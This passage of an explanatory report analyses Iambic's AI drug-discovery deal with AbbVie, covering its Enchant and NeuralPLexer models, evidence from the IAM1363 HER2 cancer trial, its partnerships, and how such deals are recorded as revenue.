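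Iambic gave a figure for Takeda's success-based payments but not for AbbVie's. The AbbVie figure may be smaller, since small companies like to publish large deal values. But AbbVie may have asked for confidentiality, and companies preparing to sell shares have to be careful about what they say outside the prospectus.

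## The AI models AbbVie will use and the evidence for them

AbbVie will work with two AI models. NeuralPLexer predicts how a molecule fits into its target protein. Enchant predicts how strongly the molecule acts on that protein and what happens to the molecule in the rest of the body.

Pharmaphorum reported that Iambic called Enchant v3 an "architectural leap" over version 2, but gave no test scores, so the scores below are for version 2, which Iambic released in May 2025. Version 3 probably improves on them, though it is unclear by how much.

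### Enchant

Enchant is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Transformers process sequences of small units called tokens, which in a chatbot are words or parts of words. According to *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers for Small Molecule Drug Discovery*, a single network in version 2 of Enchant can process token sequences made from ordinary text, protein sequences, laboratory test results and molecular graphs, which record a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them.

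Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Developers usually hide part of each sequence and make the network predict it. A program compares each prediction with the hidden part and adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the parameters capture patterns that hold for many kinds of molecule. For example, liver enzymes often break down a compound more slowly if a fluorine atom shields the spot they attack.

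Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular property, such as solubility. Chemists may have measured that property for only a few dozen compounds, far too few to train a large network from scratch, but the pretrained network already contains patterns from related properties and so has less to learn. Iambic uses a "parameter-efficient" method, which usually keeps most of the parameters fixed and adjusts a small additional set. This is quick and reduces the risk that the network memorises the few measurements instead of finding a pattern in them.

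For each molecule, Enchant predicts a value and estimates its uncertainty, which helps chemists decide how many compounds to make. If the model gives each of 100 compounds a 20% chance of being active, about 20 of them should be active. Version 2's estimates came close to this standard in Iambic's tests.

Robinson gives the size of version 3:

- It has 41 billion parameters.
- Its pretraining data came to 4.5 trillion tokens.
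- It covers more than 6,000 molecular properties.
- It can use 16 types of data, including text, laboratory tests, protein structures, images, clinical trials and records of how drugs move through the body.

The number of properties doesn't measure the model's accuracy. Version 3 is unlikely to predict all 6,000 properties equally well, because scientists have measured some for many thousands of compounds and others for very few.

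At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the model would take up about 82 gigabytes. AbbVie could run a copy on one server in its own data centre if the contract allowed it, which would help keep its unpublished compounds private. Training takes far more computing power, and Iambic chose Lambda, which rents out AI chips, to provide a cluster of Nvidia's B200 chips for Enchant.

#### Test scores

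Iambic's *Enchant v2* (2025) compares version 2 with version 1 and with TxGemma, a drug discovery model from Google DeepMind. A correlation of 1 means that predictions and measurements line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the model predicted | Type of score | Enchant v2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly compounds block various kinases | Median correlation | 0.69 | Enchant v1: 0.61; TxGemma: 0.55 |
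| How long drugs stay in people's blood | Rank correlation | 0.74 | Earlier models scored lower |
| Effect on breast cancer cells, after data on only 12 molecules | Correlation | 0.45 | TxGemma scored lower, even after fine-tuning |
| Whether rats remove a compound quickly or slowly | AUC (0.5 is a coin toss) | 0.70 | Standard laboratory test: 0.35 |

Kinases are proteins that pass on signals inside cells. HER2 is a kinase, as are the targets of AbbVie's Imbruvica and Rinvoq, so the first test is relevant to both oncology and immunology.

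Suppose the strengths of a large set of possible compounds follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and chemists make only the 10% that the model ranks highest. With a correlation of 0.55, those compounds would typically be 9 times as strong as the average one in the set. With 0.69 they would be 16 times as strong, and with perfect predictions 57 times. Enchant v2 would therefore help chemists considerably, but they would still need to test the compounds they made.

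Version 2 was more than ten times the size of version 1, and Iambic found that accuracy rose predictably with the computing power used in training. If version 3 improved as much on kinases as version 2 did, it would score 0.77. But each further gain will probably be harder, because the laboratory measurements contain random errors that no model can predict.

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to halve the amount in the blood, and it largely determines whether patients can take a pill once a day. The half-life result matters because drugmakers can test thousands of compounds in dishes but very few in people. Iambic trained Enchant on human data for about 25 drugs, 5% of a public collection, and its predictions of half-life in people improved as Iambic added laboratory and animal data. They were also better than those of earlier models trained on the whole collection. Iambic's *Enchant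 whitepaper* had reported a similar effect for version 1 with 1% of the human data, or about five drugs.

This result may partly reflect memorization. The collection consists largely of well-known drugs whose half-lives appear in many texts, and Enchant's pretraining data may have included some of those texts. Iambic may have removed them, but a test on new compounds would avoid the problem.

The comparison between Enchant and the laboratory test for predicting results in rats also needs care. Drug developers usually measure how fast liver cells in a dish break down a compound, and use this to estimate how fast an animal will remove it. In one of Iambic's programmes, the dish results did not match those in rats. Iambic fine-tuned Enchant on a small set of rat measurements and a larger set of dish measurements, and the model then predicted the rat results better than the dish test did.

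The AUC is the probability that a method correctly ranks two randomly chosen compounds, one removed quickly and one removed slowly. At 0.35, the dish test did worse than chance, and reversing its rankings would have given 0.65, not far below Enchant's score. *Scaling Multi-Modal and Multi-Task Transformers* gives different figures for the same kind of comparison, 0.74 for Enchant and 0.51 for the dish test, perhaps because it used other compounds. Iambic chose a programme in which it knew the dish test was failing, so the result shows that Enchant can help when the usual test fails, but Enchant may not beat that test elsewhere.

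#### Who ran the tests

Iambic ran all of these comparisons, though some of the data came from outside the company. On one outside set of measurements, from the drugmaker Biogen, version 2 beat both other models for every property. All the models had the same training compounds and the same test compounds, which makes the comparison fairer. But Iambic fine-tuned TxGemma itself, following Google DeepMind's published instructions, and used the 9-billion-parameter version although a 27-billion-parameter version exists.

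AbbVie could run a much stronger test by giving Enchant the structures of several hundred old compounds with unpublished results and comparing the predictions with AbbVie's records. Drugmakers often test a supplier's model this way before signing a deal. AbbVie's executives do not mention such a test in their statements, so their praise for Enchant's accuracy is weak evidence on its own.

### NeuralPLexer

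Chemists can improve a molecule more easily if they can see how it sits in its target protein. They traditionally do this by growing crystals of the two bound together and examining them with X-rays, which can take weeks or months. NeuralPLexer predicts the bound structure by computer.

*State-specific protein-ligand complex structure prediction with a multi-scale deep generative model* (Qiao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version. The paper's five authors included Miller, Iambic's chief executive, and researchers from the California Institute of Technology and Nvidia. The model needs only the protein's amino acid sequence and the drug's molecular graph. Older "docking" programs need a known structure of the protein and usually hold most of it rigid while they try out positions for the drug. They often fail when the protein changes shape as the drug binds.

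NeuralPLexer uses diffusion, the method behind many AI image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to the atoms' positions in known structures, and the network learns to undo it. To predict a new structure, the model works from coarse to fine:

1. It predicts which parts of the protein lie close to each other and to the drug.
2. It gives every atom except the hydrogens a random starting position.
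3. It moves the atoms in many small steps, using the predicted contacts and built-in physical rules, until they form a plausible structure.

The model outputs three-dimensional coordinates. Different random starts can lead to different structures, so chemists can see several possible ways for the drug to bind. The model can also predict the protein's structure without the drug, which shows how much binding changes the protein's shape.

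Qiao and colleagues tested NeuralPLexer on proteins that change shape greatly and on proteins whose structures scientists had only recently worked out. They used the TM-score, which compares the overall shape of a predicted protein with the real one and equals 1 for a perfect match. NeuralPLexer averaged 0.93 on the first group and 0.89 on the second, and scored higher than Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 on both.

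A high TM-score does not show that the drug is placed correctly, because the drug is tiny compared with the protein. Researchers usually count a drug's position as correct if its atoms lie, on average, within 0.2 nanometres of their true positions. Qiao and colleagues reported that NeuralPLexer also beat existing methods at placing the drug when it was not given the binding site.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. AlphaFold2 could not include a drug in its predictions, but AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can. Iambic (2024) previewed a replacement for NeuralPLexer, called NeuralPLexer3, that November. It uses flow matching, a method related to diffusion that usually needs fewer steps. In December 2025 Iambic said it would soon release new generations of NeuralPLexer and Enchant.

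### One molecule through the design cycle

An imaginary programme shows how the models and the laboratory work together. Suppose AbbVie wants a pill for an inflammatory disease of the brain. The pill must block its target, a kinase, without blocking a closely related protein that the immune system needs. Chemists start with compound A, which is weak and barely enters the brain. The numbers in the table are imaginary.

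| Property | Goal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration that blocks half of the target (nanomoles per litre) | 10 or less | 40 | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| How many times more is needed to block the related protein | 100 or more | 20 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| Efflux ratio | 2 or less | 6 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Solubility (micromoles per litre) | 50 or more | 80 | 12 | 90 | 60 |
| Half-life in rats (hours) | 3 or more | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |

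The efflux ratio measures how strongly cells pump a compound back out. Similar pumps protect the brain, so a compound with a high ratio will probably not reach it in useful amounts.

In the first week, software draws 5,000 variants of A. In the structure NeuralPLexer predicts, the target has a small empty space next to A that the related protein lacks. Enchant predicts the five properties for every variant, and the team chooses 50 to make. Most look promising, but the team includes a few with very uncertain predictions because measuring those will improve the model most.

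The team has to consider all the properties together, because a variant that does best on one may be unlikely to meet every goal. If the chances are independent, a variant with a 95% chance of meeting each of four goals and a 5% chance of meeting the fifth has about a 4% chance of meeting all five. A variant with a 60% chance of meeting each of the five has about an 8% chance of meeting them all, so it is the better choice.

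Automated equipment then makes and tests the compounds. Compound B fills the empty space with a greasy group of atoms. It is potent and selective, but it hardly dissolves, and the rats' livers break it down within hours. Compound C replaces a part of the molecule that the pumps recognise. Enchant had predicted an efflux ratio of 2, but the measured ratio is 4.5.

To correct that error, the team fine-tunes Enchant on the 50 new sets of measurements, and its efflux predictions for this chemical family improve the following week. Iambic updates its models this way every week for dozens of properties. After six rounds, the team reaches compound D, which fills the space with a smaller, less greasy group and keeps most of C's improvements. D is a weaker blocker than B, but it is the only compound that meets all five goals. It could still fail in animal safety studies, which test for problems the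 team did not think to include in the table.

The example assumes that machines need no more than a week to make any molecule the models generate. Some molecules need eight or ten chemical steps and take much longer. If a team avoids them to keep to its schedule, it may miss the best compound.

### IAM1363, a drug that reached patients

IAM1363 is the only drug from Iambic's platform with published results in patients. Antibodies against HER2 attach to the part of the protein outside the cell. Small molecules block the part inside and can reach tumours in the brain more easily, according to *Targeted Therapies for Each Subtype of Breast Cancer*. Lapatinib, an older pill of this kind, also blocks EGFR, which can cause diarrhoea and rashes that limit the dose patients can take.

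IAM1363 spares EGFR by binding to HER2 in an unusual way, when HER2 is in an inactive shape with part of the protein swung outwards, according to BioWorld's *Iambic's IAM-1363 shows promise in HER2+ cancers* (2026). In Iambic's laboratory tests, the drug was more than 5,000 times as selective for HER2 as for EGFR, meaning that blocking half of the EGFR would take more than 5,000 times the concentration needed to block half of the HER2.

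#### Two years to the clinic

Iambic (2025) reported that the programme took two years to reach its first trial. On the typical timings given earlier, finding a first compound, improving it and completing the safety work take four to six years. Iambic was therefore at least twice as fast as usual, but researchers had studied HER2 for decades, knew its structure and had already made several drugs against it. A programme against a new target would begin with much less information.

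IAM1363 is weaker evidence for the model AbbVie will use. Its trial began on 25 March 2024, according to Mount Sinai's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*, so the programme must have started around spring 2022. The first version of Enchant finished training in early 2024, when the molecule already existed. Qiao and colleagues introduced NeuralPLexer in September 2022, several months into the programme, though Iambic may have used prototypes of both models earlier. The drug's quick progress is therefore evidence of the quality of Iambic's chemists, automated laboratories and earlier software, but provides little evidence about Enchant v3.

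Iambic's next two cancer drugs should be a better test. One of them, IAM-C1, blocks the kinases CDK2 and CDK4 and is intended to treat breast cancer and other tumours. Iambic's tests of Enchant v2 included predictions of how strongly compounds block CDK4 and how they affect breast cancer cells. The data for those tests may well have come from the IAM-C1 programme, which would mean that Enchant helped shape the drug. IAM-C1 had not yet reached patients in September 2026.

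#### The trial

The trial has no comparison group and is open-label, meaning doctors and patients know which drug the patients are taking. The National Cancer Institute's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers* lists four parts. The table adds the number of patients planned for each part, which Duke Health's *Iambic IAM1363-01 (Cancers with HER2 Alterations)* gives for an earlier version of the trial.

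| Part | Purpose | Patients in the earlier plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the dose step by step to find a tolerable one | About 126 |
| 2 | Compare doses and choose the best | About 40 |
| 3 | Test the chosen dose in particular types of cancer | About 77 |
| 4 | Combine IAM1363 with other cancer drugs | Not in the earlier plan |

The earlier plan was for about 243 patients. Iambic has since expanded the trial to 383 patients at 48 sites, according to Veeva's *A Phase 1/1b Study of IAM1363 in HER2 Cancers*, and expects to finish in March 2028. One possible partner drug is zanidatamab, an antibody from Jazz Pharmaceuticals, which agreed to supply it for tests with IAM1363 in breast cancer.

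Patients whose cancer has a HER2 abnormality can join the trial if the cancer grew despite their last treatment or if they could not tolerate that treatment. The trial excludes people with serious heart disease and most people who have had a certain kind of lung inflammation. These exclusions reduce the risk to patients, because some existing HER2 drugs can harm the heart or lungs, but they also make the group healthier than many people with advanced cancer.

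Part 3 limits the number of patients who receive a drug that does not help them. Each group starts small and grows only if enough tumours shrink. For example, doctors might treat 15 people with one type of cancer, stop if no more than one responds, and otherwise expand the group to 25.

Iambic has completed part 1 and moved two doses into part 2. Patients joining part 2 include people with tumours that have spread to the brain.

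#### Responses and side effects

Iambic presented its first results at a European cancer congress in Berlin in October 2025. They cover patients who took at least 960 milligrams a day:

- Of 18 patients with measurable tumours outside the brain, 28%, or five people, had a partial response.
- Of three patients with measurable tumours in the brain, one had a partial response.

A partial response generally means the combined diameter of the measured tumours outside the brain shrank by at least 30%. Some patients who responded had already taken tucatinib (another HER2 pill) or trastuzumab deruxtecan (an antibody that carries chemotherapy into cancer cells).

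Advanced tumours rarely shrink that much without treatment, so these results are good evidence that IAM1363 acts against cancer, even without a comparison group. They don't show how well it works. With five responses in 18 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true response rate runs from about 10% to 53%. With one response in three patients, it runs from 1% to 91%. The patients also had several types of cancer, and the drug may work much better in some than in others. Iambic did not say how many of the responses a second scan had confirmed.

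Iambic described the drug's safety as encouraging but did not say how many patients had side effects. Those figures matter because low rates of diarrhoea and rash would be the best sign that the drug spares EGFR in people as well as in the laboratory.

The trial has continued since then, and in December 2025 Iambic said more clinical results were coming. Hospitals and public registries confirm the trial's design and start date, but the response figures come from Iambic.

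IAM1363 also has a strong competitor in zongertinib, another pill that blocks HER2 and spares EGFR, made by the German drugmaker Boehringer Ingelheim. The ASCO Post's *HER2-Selective TKI in Advanced Solid Tumors with HER2 Alterations* describes results from 105 patients, and the FDA approved the drug for some lung cancers in August 2025. Iambic reported that IAM1363 worked better than zongertinib in laboratory models of lung cancer, but only a trial in patients could show whether IAM1363 is the better drug.

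### What a cancer drug shows about immunology and neuroscience

Some of the evidence applies to all three of AbbVie's disease areas. Pills for arthritis or migraine need many of the same properties as cancer pills, and Iambic tested Enchant on several of those properties. Selectivity also matters outside cancer. Rinvoq, for example, blocks the kinase JAK1 more than its close relative JAK2, which helps the body make blood cells. Iambic's skill in designing drugs that selectively block HER2 over EGFR is useful for that kind of problem.

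AbbVie can learn less from the trial of IAM1363 about safety in immunology. A person with advanced cancer may accept severe side effects for a few more months of life, but someone with eczema may take a pill for decades and has other treatments, so even a rare harm can make a drug unacceptable. Drug developers compare the amount that causes harm with the amount that works. If a drug works at a blood level of 100 units and causes harm at 300, its safety margin is three. That might be enough for a cancer drug, but a company would usually want a much wider margin for an eczema drug.

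A trial of IAM1363's size could not detect rare harms reliably. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one case would be about 32%, even if all 383 planned patients took the drug. In 2021, nine years after the related drug Xeljanz reached the market, the FDA added serious heart problems and death to Rinvoq's boxed warning, its strongest type of warning. It did so because a large safety trial of Xeljanz had found more heart problems and cancers than with older arthritis drugs.

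The responses Iambic reported also came at much higher doses, 960 milligrams a day or more, while most arthritis patients on Rinvoq take 15 milligrams a day. Drugs with high daily doses cause liver injury more often, though a higher dose does not always make a drug more dangerous. An immunology programme would probably aim for a much lower dose.

The shrinkage of one patient's brain tumour is encouraging for neuroscience, since the drug must have reached the tumour. However, tumours often damage the barrier that protects the brain, so a drug can enter a tumour and still be largely absent from the healthy tissue around it. A drug for Parkinson's disease or depression has to cross an intact barrier. Enchant v2's tests on Biogen's data included the efflux ratio, which measures how strongly cells in a dish pump out a compound, but even a good prediction of that ratio is only indirect evidence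 of how much of a drug would enter a person's brain.

AbbVie could learn fairly early whether a neuroscience drug from the collaboration reaches the brain. In phase 1, doctors can measure the drug in volunteers' spinal fluid and, for some target proteins, use a scan to see how much of the protein it occupies. Finding out whether the drug helps takes much longer. Doctors can see a tumour shrink within weeks, but they often have to judge a psychiatric drug from patients' answers to questionnaires, and many patients improve on a placebo. AbbVie would need to test such a drug in a phase 2 trial with a comparison group, however well the models had designed the molecule.

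## How the deal fits Iambic's revenue model

Iambic had no drug on the market in 2026, so its revenue came mainly from partners such as AbbVie, and investors covered the rest of its spending. The company can earn money from its technology by developing its own drugs or by selling discovery work and access to its AI models to other companies. Iambic describes its drugs as advancing "both internally and in partnership".

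### Its own drugs and its partners' drugs

When Iambic develops a drug itself, it pays for the laboratory work and the trials, and keeps the profit if the drug succeeds. It could also sell the rights after a successful early trial, when buyers pay much more, as AbbVie's other deals show.

When a partner pays for the trials instead, Iambic risks far less but receives only milestone payments and a royalty.

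The table compares the two routes for one hypothetical drug about to enter phase 1. The three phases cost $25 million, $60 million and $250 million. If regulators approve the drug, its sales are $1.5 billion a year for ten years, and its owner keeps 40% as profit. With a partner, Iambic would instead receive the $105 million yearly royalty from the earlier example. The chances of success are the averages that BIO and its partners reported.

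| | Iambic keeps the drug | A partner develops it |
|---|---|---|
| Most that Iambic could spend on trials | $335 million | Nothing |
| Iambic's yearly income if regulators approve the drug | $600 million | $105 million |
| Iambic's loss if the drug fails in phase 2 | $85 million | Nothing |
| Average result over all outcomes | $380 million gain | $83 million gain |
| The same average in today's money, at 10% a year | About $65 million | About $25 million |

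Keeping the drug is worth more on average, even after allowing for the long wait, though milestone payments would narrow the gap. But about 92% of such drugs never reach the market, and each failure would cost Iambic at least $25 million. Iambic has three drugs in or close to human trials, too few to rely on the average. At this failure rate, there is a 78% chance that all three will fail. Income from partners would help the company survive that.

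Iambic can sell another customer access to NeuralPLexer at little extra cost, while each new programme to design drugs for a partner takes up chemists and laboratory equipment. Customers usually pay for access whether or not a drug works, but they seldom give the supplier a share of the proceeds from a successful drug.

Iambic set aside $105 million of the money from its listing for its own three cancer drugs and $20 million for its AI platform, according to pharmaphorum's *Iambic prices its IPO, seeking to raise up to $160m* (2026). It uses the same models for its own drugs and its partners' drugs, so partners help pay for tools that Iambic also uses for itself.

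In a deal with royalties, the partner normally decides what happens to the drug, and Iambic receives a percentage of the sales. *Iambic's $150M IPO Tests the Promise of AI-Designed Cancer Drugs* (2026), a commentary by the investment firm Nexithon Technologies, makes the partnerships sound more generous to Iambic than they are. It argues that the partner absorbs much of the cost of the search while Iambic "keeps the option on whatever comes out the far end".

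### Iambic's six partnerships

The companies on Iambic's list of partners pay for different things, and one of them may not pay Iambic at all.

| Partner and date | What Iambic provides | Who owns the result | What Iambic receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundbeck, September 2024 | Research towards a small-molecule migraine drug | Not reported | Not reported |
| Revolution Medicines, July 2025 | Versions of NeuralPLexer trained on the partner's data, and access to a second model | Each company has exclusive rights to some targets | Up to $25 million in total |
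| Jazz, October 2025 | A trial of IAM1363 together with Jazz's antibody | Not announced; each company probably keeps its own drug | Free supplies of the antibody |
| Takeda, February 2026 | Design work on several programmes, and access to NeuralPLexer | Probably Takeda, through ownership or a licence | Upfront, research cost and technology access payments; success-based payments that could exceed $1.7 billion; royalties |
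| AbbVie, September 2026 | Work with Enchant v3 on programmes in three disease areas | Probably AbbVie, through ownership or a licence | An upfront payment, milestone payments and tiered royalties, all of undisclosed size |
| Bayer, date not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

#### Takeda, the closest match

The AbbVie deal most resembles the one with Takeda. In both, a large drugmaker chose Iambic for multi-year work on small molecules in several of the drugmaker's own disease areas. Both deals include an upfront payment, success-based payments and royalties.

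Takeda's agreement appears broader because it explicitly includes laboratory work and access to NeuralPLexer. It "initially" covers cancer and gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, so the companies could add other areas later.

Chris Arendt, Takeda's chief scientific officer, hoped the work would speed up programmes "from early project start to IND", the application to begin human trials in the United States. His remark suggests that Iambic may stay involved until a drug is almost ready for human trials. AbbVie's executives did not say when Iambic's part would end.

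#### Revolution Medicines, a sale of technology

Iambic's agreement with Revolution Medicines, a cancer drug company, is mainly about models. Revolution Medicines and Iambic (2025) announced that Iambic would train custom versions of NeuralPLexer on protein structures and collections of molecules that Revolution Medicines provides. Revolution Medicines can also use PropANE, an Iambic model that represents each molecule as a network of atoms and predicts dozens of its properties.

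Iambic and Revolution Medicines can both use the improved models. Each has exclusive rights to a limited number of targets and can claim more, which it then pursues independently. The announcement mentions no royalties, so Iambic may earn nothing from a drug that Revolution Medicines finds with these models. But Iambic gets money and can use the improved models on its own targets.

The $25 million from Revolution Medicines includes an upfront fee, milestone payments that the companies expect soon, and reimbursement of research costs. Takeda's possible success-based payments are at least 68 times as large, but the difference in value is much smaller. In the imaginary programme described earlier, the expected milestone payments came to about 7% of the headline value, or less than 4% after allowing for the wait. If the same percentages applied to Takeda's $1.7 billion, the success-based payments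 would be worth about $120 million on average, or about $64 million in present value. That is two and a half to five times the maximum from Revolution Medicines, not counting Takeda's upfront and research payments.

#### Jazz, a saving rather than an income

Jazz provides its antibody zanidatamab at no cost (Iambic, 2025). Iambic tests it with IAM1363 and capecitabine, a chemotherapy pill, in patients with HER2-positive breast cancer who have already received trastuzumab deruxtecan. Iambic did not announce any payment from Jazz, so the agreement probably adds nothing to Iambic's revenue.

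Getting the antibody free from Jazz still saves Iambic money. If 20 patients each took it for six months, and buying it would have cost $20,000 per patient per month, Iambic would save $2.4 million. Jazz learns whether its antibody works in a new combination without running the trial itself.

Nexithon Technologies counts Jazz among Iambic's "discovery partnerships" and writes that these deals bring in near-term revenue. This overstates the number of paying customers. Jazz is supplying a finished antibody for a trial and has not hired Iambic to find a drug.

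#### Lundbeck and Bayer

In September 2024, BioWorld reported that Iambic and Lundbeck were collaborating to discover a small-molecule drug for migraine, but did not give a price. Migraine also matters to AbbVie, which sells two pills for it. If Lundbeck has exclusive rights to a migraine target, Iambic cannot work on that target for AbbVie, even though AbbVie's agreement covers neuroscience.

pharmaphorum names Bayer as a partner but gives no date, disease area or terms. Bayer could be paying for several programmes, for one small study or only for the use of a model, so its name on the list is weak evidence of demand for Iambic's technology.

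### Revenue, losses and cash

Iambic's prospectus contains its accounts, because US rules require a company to publish audited figures before it sells shares to the public. pharmaphorum and Nexithon Technologies both drew on the prospectus for their articles about the listing. They reported how Iambic would spend the proceeds, but left out the figures that would show how much it depends on its partners:

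- its collaboration revenue in 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026
- its spending on research and development
- its net loss
- its cash before the listing
- the share of revenue that came from each large partner

The last figure should be easy to find in the accounts. A US company must disclose its revenue from any customer that provided 10% or more of the total, though it does not always have to name the customer.

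Iambic raised $462 million from private investors in about seven years, so it can have spent at most about $66 million of their money a year on average. Its recent spending was probably above its average, because the trial of IAM1363 had grown to 48 sites. If the $25 million from Revolution Medicines arrived evenly over three years, it would cover about an eighth of a $66 million yearly budget.

Payments from partners do not seem to have covered most of Iambic's costs, because the company kept selling shares. It raised more than $100 million from private investors in November 2025 (Iambic, 2025). In April 2026, two months after announcing the Takeda deal, it filed for another private offering of about $50 million, according to newest-business.pages.dev, which lists companies' notices to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The October listing brought in $150 million. Some of this money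 was for expansion, so the share sales do not measure Iambic's losses.

A newly listed US company must normally publish its first quarterly report within 45 days of its registration taking effect, so Iambic's report for July to September 2026 was due around the end of November. It would contain little about AbbVie, because the companies announced their agreement nine days before the quarter ended. The annual report, probably due by the end of March 2027, will be the first to cover a full quarter of the collaboration.

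### When a payment counts as revenue

AbbVie will probably pay the whole upfront fee within weeks of signing, but Iambic may record it as revenue over several years. Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue as it delivers what it promised. If a customer pays in advance, the company lists the unearned part as a liability called deferred revenue, which it normally settles by doing the work, not by returning the money.

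Rigel's *Quarterly report [Sections 13 or 15(d)]* describes how another American drug company accounts for payments from its partners. Iambic would follow the same basic steps:

1. List the separate promises in the contract, such as a licence, research work or access to a model.
2. Work out the total price, including only those milestone payments that it can safely count.
3. Divide the price among the promises, in proportion to what each would cost if the company sold it alone.
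4. Record each part as revenue when the company keeps that promise.
5. Reassess the milestones at the end of every reporting period and correct the total if necessary.

#### An imaginary upfront payment of $40 million

Suppose AbbVie paid Iambic $40 million on 1 January for research spread evenly over four years, and the research cost Iambic $9 million a year. The figures in the table are hypothetical and in millions of dollars.

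| Year | Cash from AbbVie | Recorded revenue | Cost of the work | Deferred revenue at year-end | Cash left at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 9 | 30 | 31 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 36 | | |

Iambic would report steady revenue and a profit of $1 million on the work every year. Its bank balance would rise by $31 million in the first year and then fall by $9 million in each of the next three.

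If the work started on 1 October 2026 and was spread evenly over four years, Iambic would record only $2.5 million in revenue in 2026, then $10 million in each of the next three years and the last $7.5 million in 2030.

Iambic would also record the fee faster if it did more of the work early. Companies often measure progress by cost, so if Iambic spent half its total budget in the first year, it would record half the fee, or $20 million.

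The result changes again if part of the fee pays for something AbbVie can use immediately. Suppose $12 million of the $40 million paid for a licence to existing software that AbbVie could run without Iambic's help. Iambic could record the $12 million when it delivered the software and spread the other $28 million over the four years. Its revenue would be $19 million in the first year and $7 million in each of the next three.

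#### Milestones, royalties and cancellations

A company may count a milestone payment as revenue only when it will probably not have to reverse a significant part of it later. Drug approvals depend on a regulator, so companies normally wait for the decision before counting approval payments. Iambic might be able to count a laboratory milestone slightly earlier, for example once its own tests clearly met the contract's standard.

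Royalties are simpler because Iambic could record them only as AbbVie sold the drug. One-off payments for reaching a sales target normally follow the same rule.

The next table continues the imaginary example, showing recorded revenue in millions of dollars. In the second column, Iambic earns a $10 million milestone payment halfway through the third year. In the third column, AbbVie ends the agreement at the close of the second year and Iambic keeps the upfront fee.

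| Year | Upfront payment only | With a $10 million milestone | AbbVie leaves after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 40 |

When Iambic reaches the milestone, it has done two and a half of the four years' work, so it records 62.5% of the new payment, $6.25 million, as catch-up revenue. It spreads the remaining $3.75 million over the last 18 months. This assumes that the milestone payment is part of the price of the research. If the payment related only to a licence that AbbVie already held, Iambic would record all of it at once.

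In the third column, losing AbbVie triples the second year's revenue because Iambic no longer owes any work and so records the remaining $20 million immediately. It receives no new cash.

In August 2020, AbbVie ended two neuroscience collaborations with Voyager Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, after paying $134 million upfront for them. Voyager recorded the unearned part of that money as revenue, which helped it report a profit for the year.

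#### Estimating the undisclosed fee

Iambic's deferred revenue could help outsiders estimate what AbbVie paid, even if Iambic never publishes the amount. If the balance rose from $30 million at the end of June 2026 to $62 million at the end of December, and Iambic moved $8 million from the balance into revenue in between, new advance payments must have totalled $40 million. That total would match AbbVie's payment only if no other partner paid in advance during those six months and Iambic did not immediately record part of AbbVie's fee as licence revenue.

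### The benefits and risks of relying on partners

Money from a partner does not dilute existing shareholders. To raise $40 million at the October listing price of $16, Iambic would have had to sell 2.5 million new shares, giving the buyers about 5% of the company. With the same sum from AbbVie, shareholders give up no part of Iambic's own cancer drugs, but Iambic commits to years of work.

The AbbVie deal also reduces Iambic's dependence on Takeda. For example, if Iambic recorded $12 million a year from Takeda and $6 million from everyone else, Takeda would provide two-thirds of its revenue. Adding $10 million a year from AbbVie would reduce that share to 43%.

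Iambic also gains experience from work its partners pay for. It has no immunology drug of its own, and AbbVie can teach it what a successful one requires. If the contract lets Iambic train its models on some of the results, the deal could be worth more than its cash payments.

Income from drug discovery partnerships is irregular. Schrödinger, an American company that sells chemistry software and discovers drugs with partners, reports the two kinds of revenue separately. Its drug discovery revenue fell from about $57 million in 2023 to about $27 million in 2024, while its software revenue rose from about $159 million to about $180 million. Software customers renew their licences regularly, but milestone payments arrive only when a programme succeeds. Iambic sells some access to its models, but payments from its two largest announced deals depend heavily on success.

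Partners can also leave, often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. A new research chief may prefer other diseases, or a merger may bring in a competing technology. If each of four partners had an independent 15% chance of leaving each year, the chance of losing at least one within three years would be 86%. Iambic should expect to lose a partner at some point, and it will need enough cash to keep its scientists while it looks for another.

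A large deal did not protect Recursion Pharmaceuticals, another AI drug company, from heavy losses. Its 2021 agreement with Roche and Roche's subsidiary Genentech brought in $150 million upfront. In 2024, Recursion recorded a net loss of about $464 million on revenue of about $59 million, nearly all of it from partners. Bell reported in October 2026 that Recursion's shares had fallen from their initial price of $18 to just under $4. Recursion spent far more each year than Iambic seems to, so its losses show a risk of the business model more than they predict Iambic's results.

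Partners' programmes also compete with Iambic's own drugs for staff and equipment. Suppose its laboratories could make and test 200 compounds a week, and each programme needed 50 per round. Four programmes could then have weekly rounds, but if new partners brought the number to eight, each would have a round only every two weeks. Iambic could buy more machines and hire more chemists, but that would use up part of its partners' payments. The problem will be smaller if AbbVie makes and tests most of the molecules in its own laboratories.

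A contract may also require Iambic to keep its best scientists on AbbVie's programmes for as long as the research lasts, even if one of Iambic's own cancer drugs produces excellent results and needs more attention. Research agreements commonly set a minimum number of full-time staff to protect the partner.

Nexithon Technologies treats milestone payments as the only independent evidence that AI-designed molecules have commercial value. The payments are useful evidence, but their strength depends on the milestone. A payment for finding a first active compound shows little, because chemists can usually find one without AI. A payment for starting phase 2 would show that a partner had seen safety results in people and decided to spend tens of millions of dollars more. Partners can also show confidence sooner by adding programmes after seeing Iambic's early results, as Takeda's agreement allows.

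## The deal's part in Iambic's October 2026 share sale

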